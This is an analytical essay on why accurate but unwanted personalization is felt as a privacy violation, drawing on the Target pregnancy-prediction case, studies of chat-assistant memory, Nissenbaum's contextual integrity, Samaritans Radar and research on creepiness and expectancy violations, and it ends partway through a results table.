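# Why accurate but unwelcome personalization is judged a violation

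## What systems infer about people, and why being right is not enough

Personalization means changing what a system shows, says or does because of information about the particular user. For example, a shop might mail different coupons to different households, or a chat assistant might suggest meatless recipes to someone who mentioned months ago that she is vegetarian. Users state some of this information themselves, and the system infers the rest. People understandably complain when an inference is wrong, but they also complain when it is right. Researchers disagree about what, if anything, has gone wrong in those cases.

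### The Target story

The best-known case is the American retailer Target's attempt to identify pregnant customers before they gave birth. *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012), a New York Times article, described the reasons for it. Most people shop out of habit and rarely change stores, but their habits loosen around the arrival of a child. Birth records are usually public, so parents receive offers from competing retailers as soon as the baby is born. Target's marketers wanted to reach them earlier, in the second trimester, and asked a company statistician, Andrew Pole, whether he could identify pregnant customers even if the women did not want the company to know.

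Pole started with women who had told Target they were pregnant by joining its baby-shower registry. The registry gave him their due dates, and Target logged each shopper's purchases under an individual code, so he could see how buying changed as a due date approached. Women on the registry bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester. In the first twenty weeks they stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc, and close to delivery they bought scent-free soap and very large bags of cotton balls. Many people buy lotion, but about 25 products taken together let Pole give each shopper a "pregnancy prediction" score and estimate her due date to within a small window. He scored every regular female shopper in the national database and gave the marketers a list of tens of thousands of women who were most likely pregnant.

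About a year later, according to Duhigg, a man walked into a Target outside Minneapolis with a mailer advertising maternity clothes and nursery furniture. It was addressed to his daughter, who was still in high school, and he demanded to know whether the company was trying to encourage her to get pregnant. The manager apologized, then called a few days later to apologize again. By then the father had talked to his daughter and learned that she was due in August, and he apologized to the manager.

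Target had meanwhile grown nervous about how women would react. It mailed various combinations of advertisements to a small random sample from Pole's list, and some of the women reacted badly. The company then began mixing the baby offers with ads for things a pregnant woman would never buy, so the selection would look random. It put a lawn mower beside diapers, for example, and wineglasses beside infant clothes. An executive told Duhigg that a woman would use the coupons as long as she did not think the company had spied on her.

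Some parts of this story are better sourced than others. Pole described the score on the record before Target told him to stop talking to Duhigg. The story about the angry father comes from one unnamed employee who took part in the conversation, and the claim about disguised coupons comes from one unnamed executive. When Duhigg sent Target a summary of his reporting, the company replied that almost all of his statements contained inaccurate information but declined to identify which ones.

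*Target didn’t figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father* (2020), a critical essay from Medium reproduced in the AI Incident Database, raises further doubts. Even if the father's visit happened, the anecdote doesn't show that the score produced the mailing. If Target had sent maternity coupons to customers at random, some would still have reached pregnant teenagers whose fathers didn't know. One correct prediction also doesn't show that the score was accurate. Judging that would require knowing how many women it flagged wrongly and how many pregnant women it missed, and Duhigg gives neither number. These objections seem right, so the story is not proof that a retailer can reliably infer pregnancy from a customer's purchases.

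Whether or not the anecdote is true, Pole said on the record that some people would be uncomfortable if Target congratulated a woman on her first child when she had never told the company she was pregnant. He added that a firm can follow the law and still "do things where people get queasy." His concern was about correct predictions. The anecdote also helps distinguish two complaints that are easy to confuse. The father objected because he thought the mailer was an insulting mistake, and he withdrew his objection when he learned that it was correct. Duhigg does not report the daughter's reaction, but she might have objected that the mailer revealed her pregnancy, and its accuracy would not have answered that complaint because an accurate mailer was what would reveal it.

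### Five steps at which a person may object

If the executive's account is true, Target still collected purchase data, computed and stored scores, and used them to choose coupons, but it disguised the coupons so that customers wouldn't notice the targeting. Whether this fixed the problem or made it worse depends on where in the process the problem lay. The process has five steps: a system collects information, infers something from it, stores the result, uses it to shape what it does, and may mention it to the user.

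These steps can be far apart even in an ordinary request. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks a chat assistant to help edit a sick-leave note to her manager. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program that runs such assistants.) She writes that she woke up with a fever again and that she can send the client handoff tonight. The system collects this text, which she supplied willingly because the assistant needed it to edit the note.

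From those few words a model can infer that she may have an ongoing health problem and that she feels under pressure to work while ill, though she said neither. The inference draws on the word "again", her offer to finish a job that evening, and general knowledge of how workplaces run. She may well be happy for the assistant to notice the strain if that leads to a better note, but she may also feel that it assessed her when she had only asked for an edit.

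An assistant can store both what a user told it and what it concluded about her. If it records that she asked for help with a sick-leave note and had a fever, that record is a memory, meaning a fact from an earlier conversation that the assistant stores and brings into later ones. If it also records that she has a chronic illness and is not coping at work, that record is a stored inference. Monteiro and colleagues describe two hops, one that extracts explicit facts from the user's messages and another that derives further attributes from those facts. All the memories and inferences that a system holds about one person make up its user model of her. A user who looks through her user model will recognize a memory as something she said, even if she had forgotten saying it, but an inference is a claim the system made about her, and she can fairly ask where it came from. Storing an inference also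 turns a reasonable guess about one bad evening into a lasting description of her.

Some weeks later she asks the same assistant whether to apply for a promotion, and its answer gently favours staying in her current job because of the illness it has inferred. If the assistant does not give this reason, its use of the inference is silent, and she has no occasion to correct what it assumed about an illness she never raised. If it explains that it took her health and workload into account, the use is open and she can argue back, but her illness is also on the screen, where a colleague might see it. An assistant can also mention an inference without using it, as when a reply about holiday photographs begins by hoping that she feels less overwhelmed.

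She could accept any of these steps and reject the next one. Another user might object much earlier, to the inference itself, even if the system handled it discreetly afterwards. The complaint "It knows too much about me" fits all of these positions equally well, which makes it hard to design a remedy from such complaints.

People can object to accurate personalization even when the system has inferred nothing. In May 2025 Simon Willison, a software developer, gave ChatGPT a photograph of his dog and asked it to put the animal in a pelican costume. According to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), ChatGPT added the costume but also a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", because Willison had mentioned being there in an earlier chat. The memory was accurate and the place is no secret, but Willison objected that old conversations were interfering with a precise instruction. Axios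 also describes a far more painful case from about a decade earlier, when Facebook showed a man an automatic "Year in Review" video he had not asked for, with smiling pictures of his daughter, who had recently died of cancer. The pictures were real, but showing them to him at that time and in that form hurt him.

### What chat assistants keep

Target had to make inferences from purchases of lotion and cotton balls, but people tell chat assistants directly about their jobs, illnesses and marriages, and the assistants keep some of it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what they keep. The GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Eighty regular ChatGPT users, nearly all in Europe and the United States, obtained their histories this way and donated them to the researchers, who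 found 2,050 memory entries for 65 of them.

ChatGPT had created 96% of those entries without being asked. Dash and colleagues got this figure by searching the users' messages for phrases such as "remember" or "add to memory", which they found in only 84 cases. A keyword search will miss requests worded differently, but it would have to miss many to change the overall finding.

Personal data as EU law defines it, which includes names and details of a person's economic or social identity, appeared in 28% of the entries. Specially protected kinds of data appeared in 7%, and health data was the most common. About a third of participants had health information on file, although OpenAI had said that it trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information proactively. These percentages are approximate because a language model labelled the entries and agreed with the human annotators only 74% of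 the time.

Another finding was that 52% of entries held psychological insights, though most of these were less penetrating than the term suggests. Nearly three quarters of them recorded a desire, which could be as simple as a preference or a goal, and 14% recorded emotions. Some were still intimate, such as one noting that a user had been feeling lonely at times despite having friends and family.

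Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories were grounded in what users had said, but this figure is the average share of a memory's words that also occur in the user's history. That history included earlier memories, so part of the overlap is between ChatGPT's notes and its own previous notes. When each memory was compared with only the message that triggered it, the overlap was 47%. A separate test is easier to interpret. A language model judged whether each memory followed from the user's side of the record, and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored the memory "User likes Nirvana." That is probably true, but the user had not said it, and the stored list doesn't distinguish it from what the user did say.

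So the records were mostly accurate, but the participants had asked for almost none of what they contained. Dash and colleagues analysed the records and did not measure how participants felt about them.

ChatGPT's memory has changed since these data were collected, so the percentages describe an older system. The original feature launched in April 2024 and kept a list of separate notes. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats, and in June 2026 it began rolling out a much more capable version. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the process now builds memory from many conversations and updates it over time. For example, after July it changes the memory of a planned July trip to Singapore to show that the trip is in the past. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Chatbots Are Building an ‘Algorithmic Self-Portrait’ of You*, describes the result as an evolving profile of the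 user's preferences, goals and circumstances, and points out that health advice from one conversation could influence financial advice in another.

Users can read a summary of this profile, but OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, warns that the summary may omit details and that the list of sources under a personalized answer may not show every factor behind it. Those sources can include files and connected email as well as old chats. The page also describes a control labelled "Don't mention this again", which reduces future references to a piece of information but leaves the original source in place. The woman with the sick-leave note could use it to reduce the remarks about her health without removing the conversation they came from.

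Anthropic's assistant, Claude, has moved in the same direction. Willison's *Claude Memory* (2025) reported that Claude started every conversation with no information from earlier ones and searched old chats only when the user asked, whereas ChatGPT loaded details of earlier conversations automatically. Claude now saves topics automatically as the user chats. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memory is on by default for individual accounts, and each project has a separate store. Users can read, edit or delete every topic, and sensitive subjects such as health are excluded unless the user opts in. But deleting a conversation does not delete the memories Claude made from it.

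### The puzzle

Monteiro and colleagues found that people shown inferences from their own chats judged some of them to be both accurate and an overstep. The system was right about something they did not think it should have concluded. The woman with the fever could likewise have a grievance even if she really was ill and overworked. More data, better models and a button for corrections would help with errors, but why can a correct inference, even a helpful one, breach what a person expected, and could any gain in accuracy fix that?

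There are four main answers. The first, contextual integrity, is that privacy depends on information moving according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. On this view, the woman is wronged when an illness she disclosed to get a note edited turns up in advice about her career. The second is that people are troubled by being unable to tell how the system knew or what it will do next. The third is that people lose control over what others know and do, which can provoke reactance, the urge to resist when they sense their freedom being limited. The fourth is that unease is a poor guide to wrongdoing. A coupon for diapers may upset a customer when it appears alone but go unnoticed beside an ad for a lawn mower, though the company knows the same things about her in both cases.

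## First account: the information went where it should not

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher at Cornell Tech, developed contextual integrity to explain complaints that older theories of privacy struggled with. Her *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) deals with shopper cards, closed-circuit television and other ways of recording what people do in full view of others. If privacy means secrecy, a company that logs a shopper's purchase of lotion in a public store doesn't violate it, yet many people object to such records. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, an article critical of Nissenbaum's theory, calls it a dominant theory of privacy, and perhaps the dominant one, among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science.

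In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is any passage of information from one party to another, and it is appropriate if it follows the legitimate norms of its setting. Tenants show landlords their finances and lawyers tell clients where they trained without any loss of privacy. But someone whose good friend repeats the details of their troubled marriage has a complaint, even though every detail is true.

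The settings are areas of social life, such as health care, education and the workplace, each with its own roles, activities and aims. Their norms may be laws, or professional or unwritten rules, such as not asking a coworker about her salary.

### The five parameters

Nissenbaum describes every flow of information with five parameters: the person it is about (the subject), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition under which it passes (the transmission principle). Consent is the most familiar transmission principle, but information can also pass in confidence, by sale, in exchange for similar information, or under a judge's warrant. To test a practice, an analyst fills in all five values and compares them with the norms of the setting. If one is missing, the description is ambiguous, and people will fill the gap in different ways.

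The comparison can expose a change that is otherwise easy to miss. People on a street can see a passer-by who looks at them, but they can't see whoever is watching through a street camera. The camera therefore changes the condition of the flow, even though, as its defenders point out, any passer-by could see the same people.

*Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (Salha-Galvan and Xu, 2026) mentions an assistant that looks up a user's medical information to account for allergies when it recommends a restaurant. Suppose a woman told her doctor about a nut allergy and later connected her medical records to the assistant.

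| | She tells her doctor | The assistant picks a restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The woman | The woman |
| Sender | The woman | The clinic's records service |
| Recipient | Her doctor | The assistant and the company that runs it |
| Type of information | A medical condition | A medical condition, now serving as a dietary requirement |
| Condition of transfer | In confidence, for her treatment | Under a general permission she gave when she connected the records |

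The allergy is real, and the recommendation may well save her from a dangerous meal. But the sender, the recipient and the condition have all changed, so Nissenbaum would call this a violation on its face, pending further evaluation. The permission does not settle the matter, because Nissenbaum rejects the view that a practice respects privacy whenever people receive notice and can refuse.

The norm in restaurants is that diners mention their allergies. If the assistant asked the woman whether she had any, she would again be the sender and would know why it was asking, and the assistant would have no reason to open her records. It would learn the same fact and make the same recommendation.

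Accuracy isn't one of the five parameters. A more accurate guess about someone's health goes to the same recipient on the same terms as a less accurate one, so on this account greater accuracy alone cannot make an inappropriate flow appropriate.

The scheme fits a chat assistant less neatly when the information stays within one product. When the woman with the sick-leave note later asks about a promotion, she is still the subject and the sender, the assistant is still the recipient, and the information is still about her health, so no new party has learned anything. An analyst can find a breach only by treating career advice as a separate setting or by reading "for editing this note" into the condition under which she wrote about her fever. Nissenbaum reports that her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add a sixth parameter, use, which often appears in American privacy rules for health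 and finance. She was increasingly persuaded, though her reason was that companies can acquire data by buying the company that holds it. The extra parameter seems nearly indispensable for an assistant that keeps health, work and family information in one memory.

### When nobody sent the fact

Target had records of its customers' purchases, but none of them had told it they were pregnant. A defender of the company could say that it held the records legitimately and only drew inferences from them. Nissenbaum considers this the prevailing logic in the data industry, where companies assume they may do anything with derived data that they may do with the original. Many people have the opposite intuition, that if pregnancy is private, a shop should be more careful with records of vitamin and lotion purchases.

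Nissenbaum adopts neither as a general rule. She treats an inferred fact as its own type of information and asks whether the norms for that type allow the recipient to have it. If the norms let Facebook learn a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, Facebook violates them by inferring it from the user's friends, even if the inference is statistically sound.

She offers fertilizer bombs as an analogy. Fertilizer and diesel fuel are harmless enough to sell, but nobody would defend building a bomb by saying its ingredients were legal. American officials also proposed registering buyers of large amounts of ammonium nitrate because people could make bombs from it. Similarly, a society might restrict ordinary purchase data once people understand what the data reveal.

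This seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't identify who sent the information. Target inferred the fact itself, so a norm about who may tell whom barely applies. Nissenbaum acknowledges that inference is difficult for the theory to handle, and she mentions a research project on whether to add the origin of information to it. She also points to a problem with raw signals such as mouse clicks and location coordinates. These mean nothing to people until someone interprets them, so no norm covers them when a company collects them.

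Salha-Galvan and Xu argue that an assistant's inferences become a privacy matter when it derives sensitive knowledge beyond what the task needs or the user would reasonably expect, particularly if it keeps that knowledge or reuses it elsewhere. They don't regard inference as a violation in itself, because personalization depends on inferring what people want. To edit the sick-leave note, the assistant has to understand that the woman is ill, but it doesn't have to conclude that she has a chronic condition.

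### Ads that disclosed where they came from

In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (2019), Kim, Barasz and John tested whether people react to how information about them reached someone. They began with the everyday example of a woman who is trying to lose weight. She might tell two friends about it and still resent it if one of them told the other. She might also be willing to tell a friend herself but resent it if the friend guessed aloud, even correctly. In both cases, the friend ends up knowing something she was willing to share.

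Kim and colleagues first asked 149 people to rate 30 methods of targeting ads on Facebook, on a scale from 1 to 7 for whether Facebook should use them. The ratings varied mainly with where the information came from and whether users had stated it themselves. Methods that used information from the same website averaged 4.58, compared with 3.05 for information from other websites. Methods that used facts users had stated averaged 4.08, compared with 3.11 for facts the company had inferred.

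The next two experiments each showed everyone the same ad but varied the explanation beside it. In the first, 449 people browsed film descriptions and then saw an ad for an invented online bookstore. One group browsed within the survey site and read that the ad was based on their clicks there. Another browsed in a separate window and read that the ad was based on their clicks on a third party's site. A third group, split between the two ways of browsing, read no explanation. In the second experiment, 348 people filled in a short profile and saw an ad for an online art gallery. Some read that the ad was based on information they had stated, some read that it was based on information the advertiser had inferred, and the rest read no explanation.

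| Explanation beside the ad | Interest in the shop (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Bookstore: none | 3.87 |
| Bookstore: clicks on this site | 3.56 |
| Bookstore: clicks on another site | 2.83 |
| Gallery: none | 2.96 |
| Gallery: information you stated | 3.10 |
| Gallery: information we inferred | 2.52 |

Interest fell when the explanation disclosed tracking across sites or an inference, but merely mentioning the targeting did not significantly reduce it. Kim and colleagues also checked whether people just expected such ads to suit them less. Separate groups rated the expected fit of ads based on same-site and cross-site clicks almost identically, at 4.55 and 4.53. The gap between ads based on stated and inferred information was wider, at 4.86 and 4.54, but not statistically significant. With only 114 people in that check, a modest difference could have gone undetected.

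These results favour contextual integrity over the idea that people mind only bad targeting. They are less decisive about whether people object to inference itself. Participants in the gallery experiment had read that marketers can infer things from an internet connection or from clicks, but they never learned what the advertiser had inferred about them. Some may have disliked the vagueness rather than the inference. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that unacceptable flows made people care more about privacy relative to personalization. The statistical evidence for this explanation warrants some caution because the paper reports the same coefficient and standard error for three experiments, which may be a copying error.

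In their remaining studies, which concern trust, the researchers had 462 Facebook users look up the official explanation for the first ad in their own feeds. Users were more interested in ads whose explanations described acceptable information flows, but only if their trust in Facebook exceeded about 3.6 out of 7. Real ads differ in many other ways, so this correlation does not show that acceptable flows caused the greater interest.

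Two field experiments followed on websites where loyalty program members spend their points. On one, with 9,079 users, changing the heading "Recommended" to "Recommended based on your clicks on our site" raised the average click measure from 0.09 to 0.10. On the other, with 1,862 users, the heading "Recommended based on what you've shared with us" raised the measure from 0.08 to 0.12, though revenue did not rise. So disclosure can increase clicks when people already accept the flow of information, at least on a site they probably trust.

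### Is some information sensitive everywhere?

Privacy laws and company policies often single out sensitive types of information, such as health or finances. If contextual integrity is right, the type alone should not determine whether people object. Martin and Nissenbaum (2016), in *Measuring Privacy*, tested this with a factorial vignette survey, which systematically varies the details of many short scenarios to see how much each detail matters. They varied who received the information and what the recipient did with it, and 569 people rated how well each scenario met their privacy expectations.

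Respondents' ratings of sensitive information depended heavily on who received it and how it was used. Martin and Nissenbaum also sorted the respondents with an older questionnaire that labels some people "unconcerned" about privacy. Even this group judged that the scenarios, on average, did not meet their expectations, and respondents in every group largely agreed about what counted as a violation.

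A later study, *What Is It About Location?* (Martin and Nissenbaum, 2020), gave a nationally representative sample of 1,500 people scenarios about tracking in public places. The scenarios varied in who collected the location data, from what source, for how long, and what the collector inferred. The length of tracking lost its importance once a scenario named an inference. Martin and Nissenbaum suggest that people who worry about long tracking may really be worried about what it would reveal. People were also far more sensitive to tracking that revealed a meaningful place, such as home or work, than to tracking described as GPS coordinates, which fits Nissenbaum's point that people's norms don't apply to raw signals. People rated data brokers worst, as they had in the earlier studies. Monteiro and colleagues similarly found, using real chat histories, that people were less comfortable with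 advertisers and outside apps using an inference than with the assistant's own provider using it.

These surveys make it hard to argue that information is sensitive in itself. They don't show that the five parameters are the only ones that matter. Nissenbaum helped design the surveys around her own theory, and she and Martin did not vary whether the information was accurate.

### Samaritans Radar

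At the end of October 2014, the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched an app for Twitter called Samaritans Radar. Samaritans described it as an online safety net that would make calls for help less likely to go unnoticed. Anyone who signed up would get an email when someone they followed appeared to be in distress. According to The Independent's *Samaritans suspends app amidst fears it could be used to troll*, the app looked for phrases such as "help me" and "hate myself". The charity had consulted academic experts about the language vulnerable people use.

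The people whose tweets the app scanned had not signed up for it. *Shut down Samaritans Radar*, a petition, put the number of scanned accounts at more than 900,000 by 30 October. These people received no notice, and the person who got the alert didn't have to tell them. ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash* reported that they could opt out by sending the charity a direct message, but that only helped people who had heard of the app.

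Samaritans suspended Radar about a week and a half after the launch and, according to Civil Society's *Samaritans pulls controversial Twitter Radar app* (2014), apologized to anyone it had inadvertently distressed. It later closed the app for good and deleted the data. The chief executive, Catherine Johnstone, conceded in Civil Society's *Samaritans closes Twitter monitoring app permanently* that Radar "was not the right online tool".

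A theory of privacy as secrecy has trouble with this case, because the tweets were public and the person who received an alert could already read them. The writer had sent a remark to whoever happened to be reading, and a charity's software then sent one particular follower a judgment about the writer's state of mind. Of the five parameters, the sender, the type of information and the condition of transfer all changed, while the subject stayed the same and the recipient may have too.

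The British data-protection regulator also considered whether Samaritans had processed sensitive personal data, in a letter reproduced in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015). Samaritans had argued that it did not aim Radar at people with possible mental health issues. The regulator pointed out that the charity's own material emphasized helping vulnerable people and detecting someone who was suicidal. It concluded that Radar had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act.

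The main complaints about Radar would apply just as much to a perfect detector, though Radar itself must have flagged many people who were not in distress, since it searched for phrases like "help me". Samaritans lists the complaints as the lack of notice or consent, the possibility that bullies would use the alerts, and the risk that people would censor their tweets and so lose a place where they found support. Accurate alerts would be more useful to bullies than inaccurate ones. And if people in distress stopped writing about it, there would be fewer calls for help to notice.

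### Norms that nobody has settled

An information flow can only break a norm that exists, and it isn't obvious what the norms are for an assistant that remembers years of conversation. Nissenbaum accepts that the relevant norms may be impossible to find for some new practices, such as using a wearable device that can detect problems in a person's gait. She replies that every theory that relies on social norms has this difficulty, and that an analyst can still map the flow and evaluate it directly. The analyst considers the interests of everyone affected, then ethical and political values such as fairness and freedom, and then the aims of the setting.

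A designer can use that to judge a new flow, but it doesn't explain why a user feels that something has gone wrong when no norm covers the case. Kim and colleagues propose that people carry over the norms they know from life offline. Their experiments fit this explanation, but an assistant resembles several kinds of people at once. If the woman with the sick-leave note asked a friend about the promotion, she would expect the friend to remember that she had been ill, and might be hurt if the friend did not. If she asked someone she had hired to correct her prose, a mention of her illness would be presumptuous. Until people settle which role an assistant has, contextual integrity can support either judgment.

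Research can partly answer how far people already share norms for such systems. *What Does It Mean to Be Creepy?* (Reitinger, Wen and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the "theory of creepy" of the legal scholars Omer Tene and Jules Polonetsky as the claim that a technology seems creepy when it violates an existing norm. Reitinger and colleagues tested ideas of this kind with 200 people who used a browser extension for a week. Those with the full version saw charts of what trackers could learn from their own browsing and rated whether each was creepy. The charts they found creepy tended to be those they also saw as violating the context of the information, which supports Tene and Polonetsky. But at most 66% of them found any one chart creepy, even though the researchers had designed the charts to provoke.

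That is much less agreement than Martin and Nissenbaum found, although the two studies asked different questions. Vitak and colleagues (2023) ran a vignette survey in the United States and the Netherlands in which one of the factors was the inferences drawn from the data. They found national differences alongside shared concerns. Nissenbaum expects norms to vary between societies, so the differences are consistent with her theory, but they are a practical problem for a company that offers one assistant in both countries.

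### Custom and benefit

Some new information flows do a lot of good, but under a theory that starts from existing norms, they may count as violations just because they are new. Nissenbaum agrees that always siding with established norms would make contextual integrity "an exceedingly conservative theory". She therefore gives established norms only a presumption in their favour, which she thinks they deserve because they probably reflect a compromise already worked out among people with different interests. She concedes that critics will call this naive and say that many customs survive because they suit the powerful, and she hopes that the evaluation would expose such customs.

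Medical confidentiality shows how the evaluation is meant to work. A patient wants to keep her diagnosis from employers and advertisers, who have reasons to want it. Weighing these interests may not settle much. But if patients fear that their doctors' notes will be shared, some will lie or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. The same reasoning can justify disclosure without the patient's consent, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease to health officials to protect the public.

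In the nut allergy case, this probably favours an assistant that asks the diner about allergies over one that reads her medical file. Both protect her, but asking doesn't give patients a reason to withhold things from their doctors. The case for speaking up is much stronger if the assistant finds the allergy in the file just before she orders a dish with nuts in it.

Established practice can also be a poor guide to what people accept. Rader (2023), in *Data Privacy and Pluralistic Ignorance*, ran a survey experiment with 746 people about using devices that could infer things they might not want to disclose. Their choices depended partly on what they thought other people did and believed, yet they remained concerned about privacy. People may therefore go along with a practice because everyone else seems to, and once enough of them do, it will look like a norm. If automatic memory in assistants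 becomes customary this way, it would be presumed acceptable, and only the evaluation could overturn that presumption. Nissenbaum calls the evaluation "messy, uncertain, and burdensome", and it includes no rule for how much an inference must benefit someone before that benefit outweighs a norm.

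## Second account: people cannot tell how it knew or what it will do next

Contextual integrity compares a flow of information with a norm, but people often feel uneasy before they have worked out whether anyone broke one. Someone who sees an ad for a product she has only mentioned to a friend may not know how the advertiser found out, or whether it found out at all. According to the second account, her unease comes from this uncertainty. She can't tell how the advertiser knew, so she can't tell what else it knows, what it will do next, or whether to worry. Researchers call the feeling creepiness, and some of the theory behind it comes from research on creepy people.

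### Creepy people

McAndrew and Koehnke (2016), in *On the nature of creepiness*, define creepiness as anxiety about whether there is something to fear, or about what kind of threat it is. A mugger with a gun is terrifying, but most people wouldn't call him creepy, because his victim knows exactly what the danger is. Someone who hears a noise in a dark alley doesn't know whether he is in danger. If he is alarmed by a stray cat, little harm is done, but if he ignores a real attacker, he could be badly hurt. McAndrew and Koehnke therefore argue that humans evolved to stay alert when they are unsure. Odd strangers are harder to deal with, because it is rude to run away from someone who has done nothing wrong, but staying may be dangerous.

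In one survey, 1,341 people, mostly women, imagined that a trusted friend had just met someone "creepy" and rated how likely that person was to have each of 44 traits or habits, from 1 to 5. They were recruited through Facebook, campus emails and a psychology website. The average rating was 4.55 for watching the friend before approaching and 4.09 for asking for personal details about the friend's family. Respondents also agreed strongly (4.33) that creepy people make them uncomfortable because they cannot predict what those people will do.

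This supports the theory less than it seems to. Respondents also rated their agreement that they usually understand a creepy person's intentions. If creepiness comes from not knowing, they should have disagreed, but their average was 2.96, not statistically distinguishable from the neutral midpoint. McAndrew and Koehnke still count this result as support. They also never compared a clear threat with an unclear one, so the contrast with the mugger remains an assumption. And a man who watches a woman and then asks about her family may be unsettling because he is gathering information about her, and she may understand that he is doing so.

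Respondents tended to disagree that creepy people have bad intentions, and only 8.6% thought that most creepy people know they are creepy. This result does carry over to companies, so a company that means well could still seem creepy.

### Creepy situations

*Introducing and Testing the Creepiness of Situation Scale (CRoSS)* (Langer and König, 2018) presents a questionnaire that measures the same feeling about situations, including ones that involve technology. People rate ten statements from 1 to 7. Five measure "emotional creepiness", such as a queasy feeling or a vague sense of threat. The other five measure "creepy ambiguity", such as not understanding what is going on or not knowing how to behave.

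To test it, they made a video in which someone's computer freezes. The person starts texting a friend but, before sending the message, gets a call from "Chris from Computer Solutions", who already knows what is wrong. Some viewers thought hackers had caused the fault, some thought someone was monitoring the phone, and others described an ordinary support call. The answers from 300 Americans separated into the two components, and the answers from 302 Germans fitted two related components much better than a single one.

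In a third study, 153 Germans, mostly students, watched the video and reported how well they understood what was happening in it. Those who felt they understood it better reported less ambiguity (a correlation of -0.34), but the correlation between understanding and emotional creepiness was only -0.14, which was not statistically significant. A correlation in one student sample can't show that explaining a situation would fail to calm people. Still, if confusion were the main cause of the unease, those who understood the video better should also have reported less emotional creepiness.

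In the fourth study, a male and a female experimenter asked 128 people in a public place to fill in the questionnaire, either in the afternoon or late in the evening. People found the request creepier at night, as Langer and König had predicted. Contrary to their prediction, people found the woman creepier than the man. They suggest this is because both experimenters had been told not to smile, which people expect less from a woman. That is possible, but with only one experimenter of each sex, the difference could be due to the two individuals.

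The scale also has a drawback for testing whether ambiguity causes the unease, because half of its statements are about ambiguity. A person who knows exactly what a system did and hates it will score lower than someone who feels equally bad and is also confused. Other scales avoid this problem by measuring different things. *The Emotional and Cognitive Responses of Consumers to Innovative Practices* (Petrova, 2022), a doctoral thesis at the University of Bern, presents a 15-item scale for personalized ads that measures privacy intrusion, surveillance and unease. A high "creepiness" score can therefore mean different things in different studies.

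### Why some surprises are welcome

Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because people enjoy some surprises. Expectancy violations theory tries to explain which ones. The communication scholar Judee Burgoon developed it from her work in the 1970s on how close people stand to each other, and the textbook chapter *Expectancy Violations Theory* sets out the current version. Suppose the woman with the sick-leave note asks her assistant a month later to plan a weekend in Lisbon, and it proposes a route with few hills because she has been ill.

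Burgoon's theory starts with what a person expects, meaning what she predicts will happen rather than what she wants. People base these predictions on the setting, the relationship and what they know about the other party. The woman expected sights and restaurants. An answer that differs enough from this is a violation, and it shifts her attention from the trip to the assistant. She then tries to work out what the behaviour means and judges whether she likes it. She might take the flat route as a kindness, or as evidence that a company keeps a file on her health.

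If the meaning is unclear, she also considers who did it. Burgoon calls this "communicator reward valence", which covers everything good and bad that the other party brings to the encounter and their power to reward or punish her later. A close friend who suggested the flat route would get the benefit of the doubt, while a company that might use her health to sell her things probably wouldn't. When an act's meaning is obvious, as with a deliberate poke in the eye, it matters less who did it.

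Violating people's expectations in a way they like can work better than meeting them. Burgoon found that people who had about as many intimate conversations with their spouses as they expected were moderately satisfied with their marriages, and those who had more were highly satisfied. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarizes a 2016 study in which Burgoon and colleagues tested the theory with a machine partner. Participants found partners that pleasantly surprised them the most attractive to work with, ahead of human partners. But unpleasant surprises were no worse than expected unpleasant behaviour, which the theory had not predicted. If the same is true of personalization, learning to expect an unwelcome inference won't make users mind it less.

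Burgoon's expectations are therefore different from Nissenbaum's norms. A woman may expect an app to sell her location and still think that it shouldn't. Burgoon would call the sale expected but unfavourable, whereas Nissenbaum would call it a violation. The flat route through Lisbon, by contrast, might be a surprise that breaks no norm.

The two ideas also lead to different advice for designers. Burgoon and colleagues recommended building agents that surprise people pleasantly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that an assistant should largely avoid surprising its user, especially by using methods the user would think improbable. The assistant can still act on new ideas if it checks with the user first. Checking works well when the user would be surprised by the assistant's plans, but less well when the surprise is how much it knows. If the assistant asked the woman whether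 to allow for her recent illness, the question would reveal that it had remembered.

Even personalization that seems harmless can disappoint. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) reports that users found a companion chatbot with a stable persona more personal than one that adapted its style to them. According to the paper, this was because the adaptive chatbot varied too much to match what users had come to expect.

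According to the textbook chapter, almost every test Burgoon runs of her theory seems to give mixed results, although it did better than two rivals in a direct comparison. The chapter's author applies the theory to four requests from his own students, each made from an unexpected distance. Burgoon's original model correctly predicted one of his four responses. The revised version fits all four, but he already knew how he had responded. This flexibility limits the theory's use in explaining reactions to accurate inferences. It predicts that the woman will object if she judges the surprise to be bad, but it doesn't explain why anyone would judge a correct and helpful suggestion to be bad.

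### Recommendations with no visible cause

In *How Can They Know That?*, Torkamaan, Barbu and Ziegler (2019) tested more directly whether an unclear cause makes personalization creepy. They asked 171 people to imagine receiving nine recommendations, three each about health, hotels and films, and to rate from 1 to 5 how creepy each would feel. On each topic, one recommendation matched the person's needs exactly. Another appeared on a different device or platform from the one the person had used. For example, a streaming app might suggest a film a few hours after the person searched for it on a computer. The third appeared for no clear reason after a social activity, such as a general conversation.

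| Average creepiness (1 to 5) | Health | Hotels | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear cause | 3.71 | 3.73 | 3.47 |
| Exact match | 3.35 | 2.61 | 2.64 |
| Different device or platform | 2.84 | 2.63 | 2.54 |

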